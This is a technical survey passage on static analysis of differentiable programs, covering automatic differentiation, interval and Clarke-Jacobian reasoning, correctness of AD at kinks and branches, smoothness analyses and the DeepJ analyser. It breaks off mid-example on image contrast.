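# Static Analysis and Verification of Differentiable Programs and Gradient-Based Systems

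## Differentiable programs, derivatives and what static analysis can prove

Static analysis establishes facts about a program from its code, without running it on every possible input. A compiler does a simple form of this when it warns about a variable with no value. A differentiable program computes with real numbers, and a computer can obtain its derivatives automatically from the code. A derivative is the rate at which an output changes as an input changes. Machine learning depends heavily on derivatives, because training a neural network means adjusting its numbers, often millions of them, in the direction that the derivatives indicate. Scientists also differentiate their simulations, chiefly to find out which inputs affect a prediction most.

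Static analysis of differentiable programs typically produces a guaranteed range. For example, it might prove that a certain derivative lies between 0.88 and 0.98 for every starting temperature from 275 to 400 kelvin. Other guarantees follow from such a range. In a University of Illinois doctoral dissertation, *Static analysis of differentiable programs*, Laurel (2024) argued that automated reasoning about derivatives had lagged behind their use. To address this, Laurel combined automatic differentiation (AD), which computes derivatives, with abstract interpretation, which computes bounds for whole sets of inputs at once.

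### Three differentiable programs

The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) defines differentiable programming as a way of programming in which a machine can differentiate complex programs end to end, including their loops and data structures, so that an optimiser can tune the programs' parameters.

The most familiar differentiable program is a neural network, a graph of simple operations on real numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a tiny example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which doubles its input, adds 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. Practical networks repeat this pattern across many layers, with trained parameters in place of the constants 2 and 1. The max operation, called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, has a kink at zero and so has no ordinary derivative there. The Clarke Jacobian handles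 such points by using a set of slopes in place of the single missing one.

Numerical simulators qualify too. Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, took a simple climate model in which the global temperature T obeys

dT/dt = (Q(1 − α) − eT⁴) / R.

Here Q is the incoming sunlight, α the share that the planet reflects, e a constant that governs how much heat it radiates, and R its heat capacity. A basic solver starts from a temperature T₀ and repeatedly adds the right-hand side times a small time step. The solver only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, so we can differentiate through it to find how much the final temperature depends on T₀.

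The third example is a training loop. In its simplest form, it repeats the update w ← w − γ∇L(w), where w is the list of parameters, L is the loss (a measure of the model's error on the training data), ∇L is the gradient (the list of derivatives of L with respect to each parameter) and γ is a small step size. The loop takes a dataset as input, computes derivatives as intermediate results and returns a trained model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker et al., 2025) treats such a loop as a nonlinear dynamical system and studies which parameters it can reach.

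### How a machine differentiates code

Automatic differentiation (AD) applies the chain rule to each elementary operation of a program to compute the derivative's numerical value, exact up to rounding. Symbolic differentiation instead produces a formula for the derivative, while finite differences estimate the slope from two nearby evaluations.

The simplest version, forward mode, replaces every number in the program with a dual number a + bε. The first part, a, is the ordinary value; b is the derivative that travels with it; and ε is a symbol with the rule ε² = 0. That rule is enough to fix the arithmetic:

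(a + bε) + (c + dε) = (a + c) + (b + d)ε

(a + bε) · (c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε

The second line is the product rule of calculus, with the term bdε² gone because ε² = 0. To differentiate x·x at x = 3, write the input as 3 + 1ε, since the derivative of x with respect to itself is 1, and multiply:

(3 + 1ε) · (3 + 1ε) = 9 + (3 + 3)ε + 1ε² = 9 + 6ε.

The value is 9 and the derivative is 6, as the formula 2x predicts. For a smooth function f such as the sine or the exponential, the rule is f(a + bε) = f(a) + f′(a)·b·ε, where the factor b comes from the chain rule. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes dual numbers as Taylor series that stop after the first-order term, and notes that a program can store them in any data structure until it next computes with them. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) notes that they pass through a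 numerical solver in the same way. To find how sensitive the last temperature in the climate model is to the first, one gives T₀ an ε coefficient of 1 and every other quantity a coefficient of 0, runs the solver, and reads the ε coefficient of the last temperature.

Reverse mode computes derivatives from the output back to the inputs. Take y = x₁·x₂ + x₁ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. A forward run computes the product p = 10 and then y = 12, storing the values along the way. The backward run starts from the derivative of y with respect to itself, which is 1. Because y = p + x₁, the derivative with respect to p is also 1, and the separate occurrence of x₁ contributes 1 to the derivative with respect to x₁. The multiplication contributes 1·x₂ = 5 to the derivative with respect to x₁ and 1·x₁ = 2 to the derivative with respect to x₂. The contributions for x₁ add up to 6, so a single backward run gives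 both derivatives, 6 and 2. Forward mode would need two runs, one with the coefficient 1 on x₁ and one with it on x₂.

Reverse mode needs more memory than forward mode. The multiplication step, for example, needed the stored values 5 and 2. *Parallel Dual-Numbers Reverse AD* (2022) explains that the backward run uses the intermediate values in the reverse of the order the program produced them, so the program must keep them all. Forward mode can discard each value after its last use.

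Which mode takes less computation depends on the shape of the Jacobian, the matrix of all first partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. Forward mode computes one column per run, and reverse mode computes one row. Training might have a million parameters and a single loss, so reverse mode computes the gradient in one backward run, while forward mode would need a million runs. Blondel and Roulet credit Baur and Strassen (1983) with proving that, for polynomials built from additions and multiplications, the smallest circuit for the whole gradient is at most five times the size of the smallest circuit for the function, however many inputs there are. Forward mode takes fewer runs when there are more outputs than inputs. For example, it needs one run to compute how a network's ten output scores respond to the rotation angle of an image, while reverse mode needs ten.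 For that reason, *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses forward mode in its analysis of image distortions.

### From one point to a whole region

The result 9 + 6ε holds only at x = 3. The derivative of x·x is positive there, yet the function falls as x rises from −2 to 0. Checking more points with AD does not prove that a function is increasing, because a proof must also cover the untested points. For example, sin(2πx) has derivative 2π at every whole number, so AD returns the same positive slope at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, but between any two of those points the function falls as far as it rises.

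Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on a description of a set of values instead of a single value. The simplest useful description is an interval. Each operation needs a matching rule, called its abstract transformer. Addition of intervals is [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. To multiply two intervals, one computes the four products of their endpoints and keeps the smallest and the largest. The squaring program x·x has derivative x + x, which on the input interval [2, 4] evaluates to [2, 4] + [2, 4] = [4, 8]. This single evaluation shows that the derivative is at least 4 at every point in [2, 4], so x·x increases throughout the interval.

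The argument depends on each rule producing an output interval that contains every result the real operation can produce from values in the input intervals. If every rule has this property, so does any program composed of them. Albarghouthi traces this method of proof to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, which split a factorial program into single instructions, proved a small fact about each and combined these facts into a proof of the whole program.

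An analysis is sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Constraint solvers, which encode a network and a property as a system of equations and inequalities, can be both, but they are often too slow to use on large programs. Interval analysis is faster and still sound, but it is incomplete. Sosnin and colleagues reserve the word "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, and call sound but incomplete methods "certification"; many other writers use the two words interchangeably. When an incomplete method fails to prove a property, the property may be false, or it may be true and the computed range too wide to prove it.

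Ranges come out too wide because interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a function has the derivative x² − x + 1. On [0, 2], this derivative varies between 0.75 and 3, so the function increases. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] − [0, 2] + 1 = [−1, 5], where the lower end is reached only if x is 0 in the first term and 2 in the second. Because this range includes zero, it doesn't prove that the function increases. Splitting the region into four pieces of length 0.5 makes the proof work, since the lower bounds on the pieces are 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.25. But with four pieces per input, a program with ten inputs needs 4¹⁰ boxes, more than a million.

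This problem is worse in derivative code than in ordinary code, because one multiplication in the original program becomes two in the derivative and one division becomes four nonlinear operations, with the same variables repeated. A single step of the climate model shows the effect. Laurel and colleagues let T₀ range over [275, 400] and R over [2.65, 2.95], let e vary by up to a fifth either side of its middle value, and set the time step to 0.025. The derivative of the next temperature with respect to T₀ is then 1 − 0.1·eT₀³/R, and its true range is about 0.877 to 0.976. Interval analysis gave [0.862, 0.978]. This range is too wide because the quotient rule puts R in the numerator and R² in the denominator. The interval calculation pairs an R of 2.95 in the numerator with an R of 2.65 in the denominator, although the heat capacity R can have only one value at a time.

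One step loses little precision, but over twelve steps each loose range becomes the input to the next calculation. By the end, the interval bounds on the derivative include zero, so they can't prove that a warmer start leads to a warmer finish, even though it does. Laurel and colleagues' method bounds each rule of calculus as one unit and uses zonotopes, set descriptions that, unlike intervals, record linear dependence. It proved that the derivative stays positive for all twelve steps.

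### Which bound proves which property

People usually want a derivative bound because it helps answer a practical question. An auditor may want to know that a hiring model never ranks a candidate lower for having more experience, all else being equal. A climate scientist may want to know that a model is not highly sensitive to a measured constant. Laurel's *Research Statement* uses both examples to show how such questions become questions about ranges of derivatives. The main translations are listed below, and each applies to a whole region of inputs.

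| Property | Bound that proves it | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity: the output only rises, or only falls, as one input rises | The derivative with respect to that input keeps one sign | x² on [2, 4]: derivative in [4, 8], so x² rises |
| Lipschitz continuity with constant K: the output changes by at most K per unit of change in the input | The norm of the Jacobian never exceeds K | x² on [2, 4]: K = 8 |
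| No stationary point, hence no peak or valley inside the region | The range of the derivative excludes zero | x² on [2, 4]: [4, 8] excludes zero |
| Convexity (curving upward) or concavity (curving downward) | The second derivative keeps one sign | x³ on [2, 4]: second derivative in [12, 24], so convex |
| An equation nearly holds | The residual stays within a small range | 1 + t + t²/2 in the equation u′ = u, for t from 0 to 0.5: residual in [−0.125, 0] |

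The Lipschitz constant needs a more exact statement. A function f has Lipschitz constant K on a region X if

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all x₁ and x₂ in X,

where the double bars measure the size of a vector. If f is differentiable and X is convex, as a box is, the smallest such constant is

K = sup over x in X of ‖J(f, x)‖.

Here J(f, x) is the Jacobian of f at x, and its norm is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. "Sup" means the least upper bound, in effect the maximum. The constant is local because it holds only on X, and it can be far smaller than one that holds for every input.

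A bound on the Lipschitz constant K can prove that a classifier is robust. Suppose that the top score leads the runner-up by 3 and that each score has K = 10 around the given image. A change of size r can lower the top score by at most 10r and raise the other by at most 10r, so no change smaller than 0.15 can alter the classification. Static analysis gives an upper bound on K, so the guarantee is valid, but a bound ten times too large makes the guaranteed radius ten times smaller.

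Some rows of the table need extra conditions when a function has several inputs. A region has no stationary points if one partial derivative stays away from zero throughout it, because every partial derivative is zero at a stationary point. Gradient descent then cannot stop inside the region. If the range computed for a partial derivative contains zero, it neither proves nor rules out a stationary point. Convexity is harder to prove because the function must curve upward along every straight line, and positive second derivatives do not guarantee this. For example, x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2 has positive second derivatives 1, 2 and 1, but along the line y = −x it equals −x² and curves downward. An analysis therefore has to examine the whole matrix of second derivatives. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation*,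 compute ranges for second derivatives over a region and list the search for locally convex or concave regions as one use. The position paper *Abstract Interpretation of Automatic Differentiation* adds that some optimisation methods need a certificate of convexity.

The residual is what remains when one substitutes an approximate solution into an equation and subtracts one side from the other. In the table's example, the candidate 1 + t + t²/2 has derivative 1 + t, so u′ − u leaves −t²/2. For a differential equation, the residual contains derivatives of the candidate, so if the candidate is a neural network, bounding the residual means bounding the network and its derivatives together. A small residual shows that the equation almost holds at every point of the region. Proving that the candidate is close to the true solution requires a separate theorem about the equation, since an unstable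 equation can amplify small errors.

### Output, derivative and trained model

Bounds of this kind can concern three different objects, and a proof about one does not automatically carry over to the others.

Most work on neural network verification aims to establish whether a trained network, with its parameters fixed, produces an acceptable output for every input in some region. An example is whether a collision-avoidance network always turns an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. Such properties can be stated without derivatives, although derivatives may help to prove them.

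To analyze a derivative, a tool works on the code that AD generates, which contains extra multiplications. A derivative bound also gives an output bound, since the output at one point and a Lipschitz constant around it determine a range for the output nearby. But a tight output bound does not guarantee a small derivative. For example, 0.01·sin(1000x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, while its slope reaches 10.

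If training data may have been altered, the trained parameters are uncertain too. Consider a model with one parameter w, the loss (w − y)², and a single training example whose label y someone may have altered to anything in [0.9, 1.1]. Training starts at w = 0 with step size 0.25, so each update is w ← w − 0.5(w − y). After one step w lies in [0.45, 0.55]. After two steps the true range is [0.675, 0.825], which contains every model that a permitted alteration could have produced. Interval arithmetic on the update as written gives the wider range [0.625, 0.875] because it treats the two occurrences of w as independent, and the extra width carries into every later step. Sosnin and colleagues compute such ranges for the parameters of real networks, then check predictions against the entire range. This training-time proof covers every model in the range, whereas an ordinary robustness proof covers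 only one fixed set of parameters. To obtain a training-time proof, the analysis must include the network, the gradient and the update at every iteration.

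## What a derivative means where a program has kinks or branches

The program ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x for every input, because the second term is 0 when x is positive, the first is 0 when x is negative, and both are 0 at x = 0. Its derivative is therefore 1 everywhere. But ReLU itself has no derivative at 0, so AD needs a value to use there. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that TensorFlow and PyTorch use 0. With the dual number 0 + 1ε as input, both calls to ReLU then return 0 + 0ε, and AD gives the program's derivative as 0 instead of 1.

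No value of ReLU′(0) makes AD correct for every program. Let ReLU′(0) = c. The program ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its derivative is 1. At x = 0, AD computes c·1 − c·(−1) = 2c, which is right only if c = 1/2. But ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(x) is always 0, and AD computes its derivative at x = 0 as c² − c, which is right only if c is 0 or 1.

### The Clarke Jacobian

Instead of choosing one value at a kink, we can keep all the plausible ones. The Clarke Jacobian does this for locally Lipschitz functions, which have some finite Lipschitz constant near each point. ReLU is locally Lipschitz. A function with a jump is not, and neither is √x at 0, where the slope grows without limit. A theorem of Rademacher guarantees that a locally Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, that is, outside a set of measure zero. Such a set has no length, area or volume, like a few points on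 a line or a line in a plane. Every kink therefore has points arbitrarily close to it where the ordinary Jacobian exists, and the Clarke Jacobian consists of the limits of those nearby Jacobians and everything between them:

∂f(x) = conv { lim J(f, xₖ) : xₖ → x, with f differentiable at each xₖ }.

Here "conv" is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the limits. For ReLU at 0, the nearby slopes are 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the Clarke Jacobian is the interval [0, 1]. For |x| at 0, it is [−1, 1]. Where f is continuously differentiable, the Clarke Jacobian contains only the ordinary Jacobian. It can be larger if the derivative exists but is not continuous. For example, x²·sin(1/x), with the value 0 at x = 0, has derivative 0 there, but the nearby slopes oscillate between about −1 and 1, so the Clarke Jacobian is [−1, 1].

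The rules of calculus hold for these sets in a weaker form. For functions with a single real output,

∂(f + g)(x) ⊆ ∂f(x) + ∂g(x)

∂(f · g)(x) ⊆ g(x)·∂f(x) + f(x)·∂g(x)

∂(g ∘ f)(x) ⊆ conv( ∂g(f(x)) · ∂f(x) ),

where adding or multiplying two sets means combining every element of one with every element of the other. Ordinary calculus has an equals sign where these rules have ⊆, "is contained in".

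The opening program shows why. Its first term, ReLU(x), has the Clarke Jacobian [0, 1] at 0, and so does its second term, −ReLU(−x). The sum rule gives [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2], which contains the true value 1 along with other values. To the right of 0, the first term has slope 1 and the second has slope 0, and to the left these slopes are swapped. The slopes add up to 1 on both sides, but the sum rule also includes 0 + 0 and 1 + 1, which no nearby input produces. Interval arithmetic loses precision in the same way when a variable occurs twice. If one of the two functions is continuously differentiable near x, the sum rule becomes an equality.

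An interval only has to contain the Clarke Jacobian for a proof to be sound, because a version of the mean value theorem holds for Clarke Jacobians. If f is locally Lipschitz, then between any two inputs x and y there is a point z such that f(y) − f(x) = s·(y − x) for some s in ∂f(z). An interval that contains ∂f(z) for every z in a region therefore bounds how fast f can rise or fall there. For the opening program, whose slope away from 0 is 1, the interval [0, 2] proves that the output never falls as x rises and that 2 is a Lipschitz constant, though the smallest such constant is 1. The DeepJ analyser of Laurel, Yang and colleagues computes such intervals for whole programs.

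Ordinary AD has no such guarantee at a kink. It takes one number from each set and combines them. In the opening example the result is 0, which lies in [0, 2] but not in the true Clarke Jacobian, {1}. Sherman, Michel and Carbin's programming language λ_S (2021) returns sets instead, so its derivative of ReLU at 0 is the interval [0, 1].

### What researchers have proved about AD

A language can guarantee correct derivatives by excluding the problem points. Abadi and Plotkin (2020), in *A Simple Differentiable Programming Language*, defined a small language with branches, recursive functions and a construct for reverse-mode differentiation, and gave it two semantics. In the operational semantics, a machine differentiates a function by running it at the given input, recording the operations on the branches it takes, applying the chain rule to that branch-free record and evaluating the result.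 The denotational semantics assigns each program a mathematical function, with derivatives defined as in ordinary calculus. They proved that the two semantics always agree, even when differentiations are nested or a function's definition uses its own derivative.

The drawback of this restriction is that a comparison such as x < 0 has no result when x is exactly 0. ReLU written with that comparison therefore has no value at 0, and so no derivative there. The restriction also rules out the program "if x = 0 then 0 else x". This program computes the identity function, but AD returns a derivative of 0 instead of 1 at x = 0 because it differentiates the constant in the first branch.

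Mazza and Pagani (2020), in *Automatic Differentiation in PCF*, found it unexpected that such a standard function has no value at a point. They instead kept the usual meaning of comparisons and worked out how often AD is wrong. They studied an idealised functional language that can express any computation, including functions that take other functions as arguments. They proved that both forward and reverse mode compute the true derivative wherever it exists, except on a set of measure zero.

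Mazza and Pagani's proof depends on what they call stable points. An input is stable if the program takes the same branches and makes the same number of recursive calls on every input close enough to it. Near a stable point we can replace the program with a branch-free one, for which AD is always correct. It then remains to show that the unstable points have measure zero, though there can be infinitely many of them. For example, the program "if x·y = 0 then 0 else x·y" computes the product x·y, whose gradient is (y, x), but AD returns (0, 0) everywhere on both axes, which is correct only at the origin. Mazza and Pagani also showed that if the language's basic operations are constants, addition and multiplication, all the failures lie where one of a countable list of nonzero polynomials equals zero. They traced the almost-everywhere result back to a 1976 thesis by Joss, who proved it for forward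 mode in a simpler language with assignments and jumps.

These theorems concern points where the function has a derivative. Most ReLU networks also have points where it has none. Lee, Yu and colleagues showed that the common argument that these points are too rare to matter fails as usually stated. Let f(x) = 1/2 for every x and g(y) = ReLU(y − 1/2) + 1/2. Each function is differentiable almost everywhere, and so is g(f(x)), which is constant. But applying the chain rule requires g′(1/2) at every x, and that derivative does not exist. They also constructed two continuous functions, each differentiable almost everywhere, whose composition is non-differentiable on a set of length 1/2.

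Lee, Yu and colleagues excluded such constructions by considering only functions that are piecewise analytic under analytic partition, or PAP. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point. The inputs of a PAP function can be divided into finitely or countably many pieces, with an analytic formula for the function on each piece and analytic formulas for the boundaries between pieces. They knew of no primitive function in practical AD systems that falls outside this class.

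Every PAP function has at least one intensional derivative, which we obtain by differentiating the formula for each piece and using the result on that piece. A function can have several because we can divide it into pieces in different ways. For ReLU, we can use the formula 0 for x < 0, x for x > 0, and c·x at the single point x = 0, which makes the derivative there c, for any c we choose. Intensional derivatives satisfy the chain rule at every input and agree with the ordinary derivative almost everywhere. So if an AD system uses an intensional derivative for each primitive, it computes an intensional derivative of the whole program.

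The condition on primitives can fail in practice. TensorFlow and PyTorch give √x an infinite derivative at 0. The program √(x·0) always returns 0, but when they differentiate it, they multiply 0 by infinity and return "not a number" for every x. An intensional derivative of the square root whose value at 0 is 0 would avoid the error.

### Gradient descent can reach the exceptional points

If AD is wrong only on a set of measure zero, a randomly chosen input avoids that set with probability 1. In gradient descent, a random start does not guarantee that later steps also avoid it, because the algorithm computes those points from the program itself. *ωPAP Spaces* (Huot, Lew and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to Mazza and Pagani's informal conclusion that gradient descent from a random start would never use a wrong derivative.

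Their program depends on the step size γ. It adds 1 to the input x until the result u is nonnegative, and counts the additions, n. If u is positive, it returns (u − n)²/(2γ). If u is exactly 0, it returns u/γ + n²/(2γ). Since x = u − n, both formulas equal x²/(2γ), a parabola with its minimum at 0 and derivative x/γ.

From a typical start the first formula applies, and AD correctly gives x/γ. The next point is x − γ·(x/γ) = 0, the minimum, where gradient descent should stop. But at 0 the second formula applies, with n = 0, and AD gives its derivative as 1/γ. The next point is 0 − γ·(1/γ) = −1. The second formula also gives 1/γ there, so the point moves to −2, then −3, and so on without end. AD is wrong only at 0 and the negative whole numbers, but every start leads to one of them. PyTorch diverged on this program when Huot and colleagues ran it.

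Choosing the step size at random does not help if the start is fixed. For a fixed start x₀ other than 0, the program "if x = x₀ then x₀² else x²" computes x², but AD returns a derivative of 0 at x₀, so gradient descent never moves. Huot and colleagues proved that choosing both at random is enough for a PAP function that is bounded below and whose gradient has Lipschitz constant L. When the start and step size are drawn from a continuous distribution, with the step size between 0 and 2/L, the true gradient tends to 0 with probability 1, even though the algorithm uses AD's gradients.

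The theorem applies to functions with smooth gradients whose code contains branches. The loss of a ReLU network generally has kinks, where the gradient jumps, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also assumes exact real arithmetic. Huot and colleagues extended the correctness results to recursion and higher-order functions by generalising PAP functions to a larger class, ωPAP, which includes programs that run forever on some inputs. They proved that AD computes an intensional derivative for these programs as well.

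### When the two sides of a branch agree

A kink leaves the output continuous, but a branch can also make it jump. The output of "if x ≥ 0 then 1 else −1" jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0. Both branches are constant, so AD returns 0 for every input, which is the true derivative everywhere except at x = 0. An analysis that bounded the derivative on each branch and combined the results would obtain [0, 0] and wrongly conclude that the output never changes.

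To prevent this, both sides must agree on the boundary. For a program "if b then g else h" with g and h continuous, the output is continuous if g and h return the same value at every input where the condition b is about to change. If g and h are also locally Lipschitz, so is the whole program, and for the usual kinds of condition the convex hull of the two branches' Clarke Jacobians contains the true one at the boundary. Three versions of a branch at x = 2 show the possible outcomes:

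| Program | Values at x = 2 | Slopes at x = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| if x ≤ 2 then x² else 4x − 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | differentiable |
| if x ≤ 2 then x² else 3x − 2 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | kink, Clarke Jacobian [3, 4] |
| if x ≤ 2 then x² else 3x | 4 and 6 | 4 and 3 | jump, no Clarke Jacobian |

No algorithm can check this condition for every program. For any program Q, let h(y) be 1 if Q halts within |y| steps and 0 otherwise. The program "if x < 0 then 0 else h(y)" always finishes. If Q never halts, both branches return 0 and the program is continuous. If Q halts, the branches disagree at x = 0 for every sufficiently large y. An algorithm that could always decide whether the branches agree could also decide whether Q halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs. A sound analysis must therefore reject some programs that are continuous.

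### Proving continuity and smoothness from code

*Continuity Analysis of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2010) presents an automatic analysis for proving that a program is continuous. It is aimed at software whose inputs are slightly wrong, such as a controller that reads an imperfect sensor or a handheld device that uses slightly stale satellite data. The analysis handles branches as in the school proof for a piecewise function, by showing that each branch is continuous and that the branches agree on the boundary.

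The basic step of a sorting program, "if a > b then swap a and b", is continuous because swapping changes nothing at the boundary a = b, so the analysis can accept it. The analysis must reject "if a > b then return 2 else return 1", which gives the position of the smaller number, because the branches return 2 and 1 at a = b. For sorting as a whole, if each number in a list changes by at most 1, each entry of the sorted list also changes by at most 1.

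Twelve years later, *Smoothness Analysis for Probabilistic Programs with Application to Optimised Variational Inference* (Lee, Rival and Yang, 2022) showed that this analysis and a revised version from 2012 were unsound. One source of error was the difference between continuity in each input separately and continuity in all inputs together. Consider h(x, y) = xy/(x² + y²), with h(0, 0) = 0. If either input stays fixed, h is continuous in the other. But on the line y = x, h equals 1/2 everywhere except at the origin, where it is 0. The 2010 analysis had a rule that inferred continuity in both inputs together from continuity in each. The 2012 version considered continuity in each input separately, but assumed that running two programs with this property in sequence preserved it. The sequence "y := x; z := h(x, y)" is a counterexample, because z is 1/2 for every nonzero x and 0 at x = 0.

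Loops caused another error. In one counterexample, a loop runs while 0 < x < 1. Each pass doubles x, up to a maximum of 1, and adds the increase in x to y. Each pass is continuous, and a pass at x = 0 or x = 1 would change nothing, so the loop met the conditions of both analyses. But if x starts just above 0, the loop adds almost 1 to y, and if x starts at 0, the loop never runs and adds nothing. Lee, Rival and Yang argued that such errors are easy to make and hard to notice, though not hard to fix.

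Their own analysis covers several smoothness properties, including continuity, differentiability and local Lipschitz continuity. For each output variable, it computes one set of inputs that the output may depend on and another set in which the output is certainly smooth when they all vary together. It also computes which inputs may affect whether the program terminates. For two commands in sequence, it declares the final output smooth in an input only if three conditions hold:

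- The first command uses that input smoothly in every intermediate variable that the final output depends on.
- The second command is smooth in every intermediate variable that the input affects.
- The input cannot affect termination.

The dependency sets prevent a mistake that both earlier analyses made. Suppose the first command sets y to 0 if x < 0 and to 1 otherwise, and the second sets z := x + y. The earlier rules allowed a proof that z is continuous in x, because the first command leaves x unchanged and the second is continuous in x. But z is discontinuous at x = 0, because y jumps there. The new analysis records that z depends on y and that y may jump as x changes, so it does not declare z smooth in x.

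For differentiability, the analysis accepts "y := x·x" as smooth in x, and it must reject "if x ≥ 0 then s := 1 else s := −1". Whenever a variable appears in a condition, the analysis stops treating any output as smooth in that variable. If a program runs these two commands in sequence, the analysis treats neither y nor s as smooth in x, even though the branch never assigns to y. It also rejects ReLU written as a branch because, unlike Chaudhuri and colleagues' analysis, it does not check whether the branches agree on the boundary. It accepts calls to the library's ReLU function as locally Lipschitz only because its designers entered that fact by hand.

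Lee, Rival and Yang proved that the analysis is sound for any property that meets five conditions. The most important is that if two functions have the property, their composition must have it too. Continuity in each variable separately fails this condition, as the example with h shows.

The analysis is for probabilistic programs, which draw random numbers. Users of these programs often need the derivative of an average over the random draws. A common estimator draws samples, differentiates the program on each one and averages the results. In one example, the quantity to be averaged jumps up by 3/2 when a random number z₂ rises past 0, and a parameter θ₂ sets the mean of z₂. Raising θ₂ moves more samples past the jump, which raises the average, but the derivative at any single sample leaves this effect out. The missing term equals 3/2 times the probability density of z₂ at 0. The estimate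 is therefore wrong on average, even though automatic differentiation is correct for almost every sample. In Pyro, a probabilistic programming language built on PyTorch, the parameters converged to (0, 0), where the true derivative with respect to θ₂ is about 0.6. The best parameters are about (0.95, 1.52).

Their tool applies the estimator only to variables for which it can prove smoothness, and uses a noisier but more widely valid one for the rest. On 14 Pyro programs, including the small example, the analysis found exactly the variables and parameters that its designers had identified by hand. It first had to compute ranges for the numerical variables, since x/y is smooth if y stays between 1 and 10 but not if y may be 0. Pyro's default choice violated the smoothness requirement in two programs: the small example and an image model that divides by a random number that can be zero.

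For many of the other programs, differentiability was too strict a requirement. In one part of a model for labelling cells, the analysis proved differentiability in only 8 of 15 variables and parameters, but local Lipschitz continuity in all 15. Lee, Rival and Yang proved that local Lipschitz continuity is enough for the estimator to be right on average if some further regularity conditions hold. Their tool does not check those conditions.

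## Bounding first derivatives with intervals of dual numbers

A proof that a program is locally Lipschitz shows that a finite constant exists but doesn't give its value. Laurel and colleagues' 2022 analyser, DeepJ, computes an upper bound on that constant for a chosen region of inputs by running forward-mode AD with intervals in place of numbers. It represents each variable as a dual interval V + Dε, where V contains every value the variable can take on the region and D contains every slope it can have there, including the whole Clarke Jacobian at a kink.

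DeepJ was applied mainly to image classifiers. An engineer may want to know how strongly a network's scores respond to the amount of haze in a picture, or to the angle if the picture is slightly rotated. The analysis must then cover both the network and the code that alters the image. That code contains divisions and cut-offs, which earlier tools for bounding network derivatives could not handle.

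### Arithmetic on dual intervals

The rules are those for dual numbers, with interval arithmetic in place of ordinary arithmetic:

(V₁ + D₁ε) + (V₂ + D₂ε) = (V₁ + V₂) + (D₁ + D₂)ε

(V₁ + D₁ε) · (V₂ + D₂ε) = V₁·V₂ + (V₁·D₂ + D₁·V₂)ε

(V₁ + D₁ε) / (V₂ + D₂ε) = V₁/V₂ + ((D₁·V₂ − V₁·D₂) / V₂²)ε, if V₂ does not contain 0

f(V + Dε) = f(V) + (f′(V)·D)ε, if f is smooth on V

The input of interest starts with D = [1, 1], and constants and all other inputs start with D = [0, 0]. To bound the slope of x·x on [2, 4], we multiply [2, 4] + [1, 1]ε by itself and get [4, 16] + [4, 8]ε. If a program divides by an interval that contains 0, or takes the logarithm of one that reaches 0, DeepJ can't bound the derivative, so it treats every real number as a possible slope for that expression and everything computed from it.

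The minimum of two quantities needs its own rule, because its slope depends on which quantity is smaller. If V₁ lies entirely below V₂, the result is V₁ + D₁ε, and if V₁ lies entirely above V₂, the result is V₂ + D₂ε. If the two value intervals overlap, either quantity could be the smaller one, so DeepJ computes

min(V₁ + D₁ε, V₂ + D₂ε) = min(V₁, V₂) + hull(D₁, D₂)ε.

Here min(V₁, V₂) runs from the smaller lower endpoint to the smaller upper endpoint, and the hull is the smallest interval that contains both D₁ and D₂. The hull also covers inputs where the two quantities are equal, because the Clarke Jacobian there lies between the two slopes.

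The rule for max mirrors the rule for min. ReLU is max(0, x), so on the input interval [−1, 1] it gives [0, 1] + [0, 1]ε. The derivative interval doesn't depend on how much the value intervals overlap. On [−0.001, 5] it is still [0, 1], although the slope is 1 on nearly all of that interval.

For a branch "if g > c then p else q", DeepJ evaluates both sides if the value interval of g contains c, and takes the hull of the results. When g is a single input variable, DeepJ also narrows that variable's value interval on each side. For example, in the program "if x > 0 then x² else 0" on [−1, 1], DeepJ evaluates x² only on [0, 1], where its slope lies in [0, 2]. The other side has slope 0, so the hull is [0, 2], which proves that the output never falls as x rises. Without the narrowing, the slope of x² would range over [−2, 2] and the proof would fail.

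The language contains arithmetic, the standard smooth functions and branches, but its functions cannot take other functions as arguments. It also excludes recursion and unbounded loops, because these could divide a program into infinitely many pieces, and the theory behind the branch rule requires a finite number. Loops with a fixed number of steps can be written out step by step, as Laurel and colleagues later did for the climate solver. The two sides of each branch must also agree on the boundary. DeepJ does not check this condition, so the programmer or a separate analysis must.

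### Worked example: image contrast

Laurel and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has just two input pixels, a bright one with value 0.95 and a dark one with value 0.2. Before the pixels enter the network, the program changes each one to

x′ = max(0, min(1, (x − 0.5α) / (1 − α))).

The fraction equals 0.5 + (x − 0.5)/(1 − α). It multiplies the pixel's distance from mid-grey by 1/(1 − α), which raises the contrast. The min and max keep the result between 0 and 1. The aim is to bound how fast the network's outputs change with α when α lies in [0, 0.1].

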